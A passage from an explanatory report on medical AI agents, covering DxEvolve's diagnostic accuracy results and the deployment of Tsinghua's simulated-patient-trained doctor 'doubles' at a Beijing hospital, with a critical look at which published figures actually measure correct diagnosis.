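| Chinese hospital, diseases not covered in training | 17.1 points | 4.5 points |

The lessons also helped at another hospital, but only about half as much. They helped with new diseases too (liver abscess and urinary tract infection), which suggests that some lessons were about how to investigate a patient rather than how to recognise one illness. Although the agent had written the lessons in English, they added 6.3 points on the original Chinese records.

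Most of the learning came early here too. The first 1,000 patients raised accuracy by about 9 points and the next 1,000 by only 0.9. Two clinicians who didn't know when the agent had written each lesson gave later lessons a higher average rating (4.47 out of 5) than early ones (4.17), but they rated only 20 lessons from each period.

On a separate set of 80 patients, DxEvolve reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for doctors in an earlier study. The doctors had all the evidence from the start, while DxEvolve had to ask for it. With only 80 patients, the 1.6-point gap is too small to show that either was better.

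These results support the general method of storing lessons in text and retrieving them for later patients. They provide little evidence about simulated feedback, because DxEvolve learned from diagnoses that doctors had made in real patients. Agent Hospital lacks a comparable test, in which an agent with lessons only from simulated patients diagnoses real patients with and without those lessons.

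### Use at a Beijing hospital

*Beijing Daily*'s *已开设26个科室，清华AI医院越来越“聪明”* (2026) reports that more than 40 doctors at Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital now use a version of the Tsinghua system with real patients. Each doctor has a digital double, an agent that listens to the consultation, drafts the medical record and suggests tests, diagnoses and treatments. The human doctor makes every final decision. The double starts as a doctor agent trained on simulated patients, then adapts to its doctor's habits.

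Tairex, a company that grew out of Tsinghua AIR, presented the latest version in October 2026. Ma Aiping (2026) reports in *多智能体协同生态系统将构建医生分身智能体* that the company has built 54 AI doctors and millions of simulated patients, whose data it generates from medical guidelines and literature. By July, 18 of the hospital's outpatient departments were testing the system.

| Reported figure | What it measures | Does it bear on correct diagnosis? |
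|---|---|---|
| 54 AI doctors and millions of simulated patients | Scale | No |
| More than 1,400 real patients seen by one neurologist with his double | Amount of use | No |
| 30% gain in doctors' efficiency | Time spent on outpatient visits | No |
| More than 90% of suggestions adopted | Agreement with the doctor | Indirectly |
| More than 96% on MedQA | Answers to exam questions | Indirectly |

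The efficiency figure comes from statistics on how long outpatient visits take. Faster note-taking would shorten visits by the same amount whether the suggested diagnoses were right or wrong. A time saving of that size would still matter to a busy clinic, and the neurologist told *Beijing Daily* that he uses the time to answer more of his patients' questions.

*医生决策、AI当“分身团队”，能否破局医疗资源不均* (Ma Xiaohua, 2026) compares the MedQA score with the human expert average of 87%. Several general-purpose models now also score above 96%, so the MedQA score doesn't show what the simulated patients contributed.

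The adoption rate comes closest to measuring diagnostic quality, because a doctor who had examined the patient would reject many bad suggestions. But it covers treatment advice as well as diagnoses, and a doctor may accept a plausible suggestion without checking it carefully. The rate settled above 90% only after a double had handled 200 cases with its doctor. By then, the double had learned how that doctor thinks, so its suggestions may match the doctor's judgement even when that judgement is wrong.

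The adoption rate for a double's first few cases would be better evidence about simulated feedback, because the agent has learned little from its human partner at that point. *Beijing Daily* gives only the later rate.
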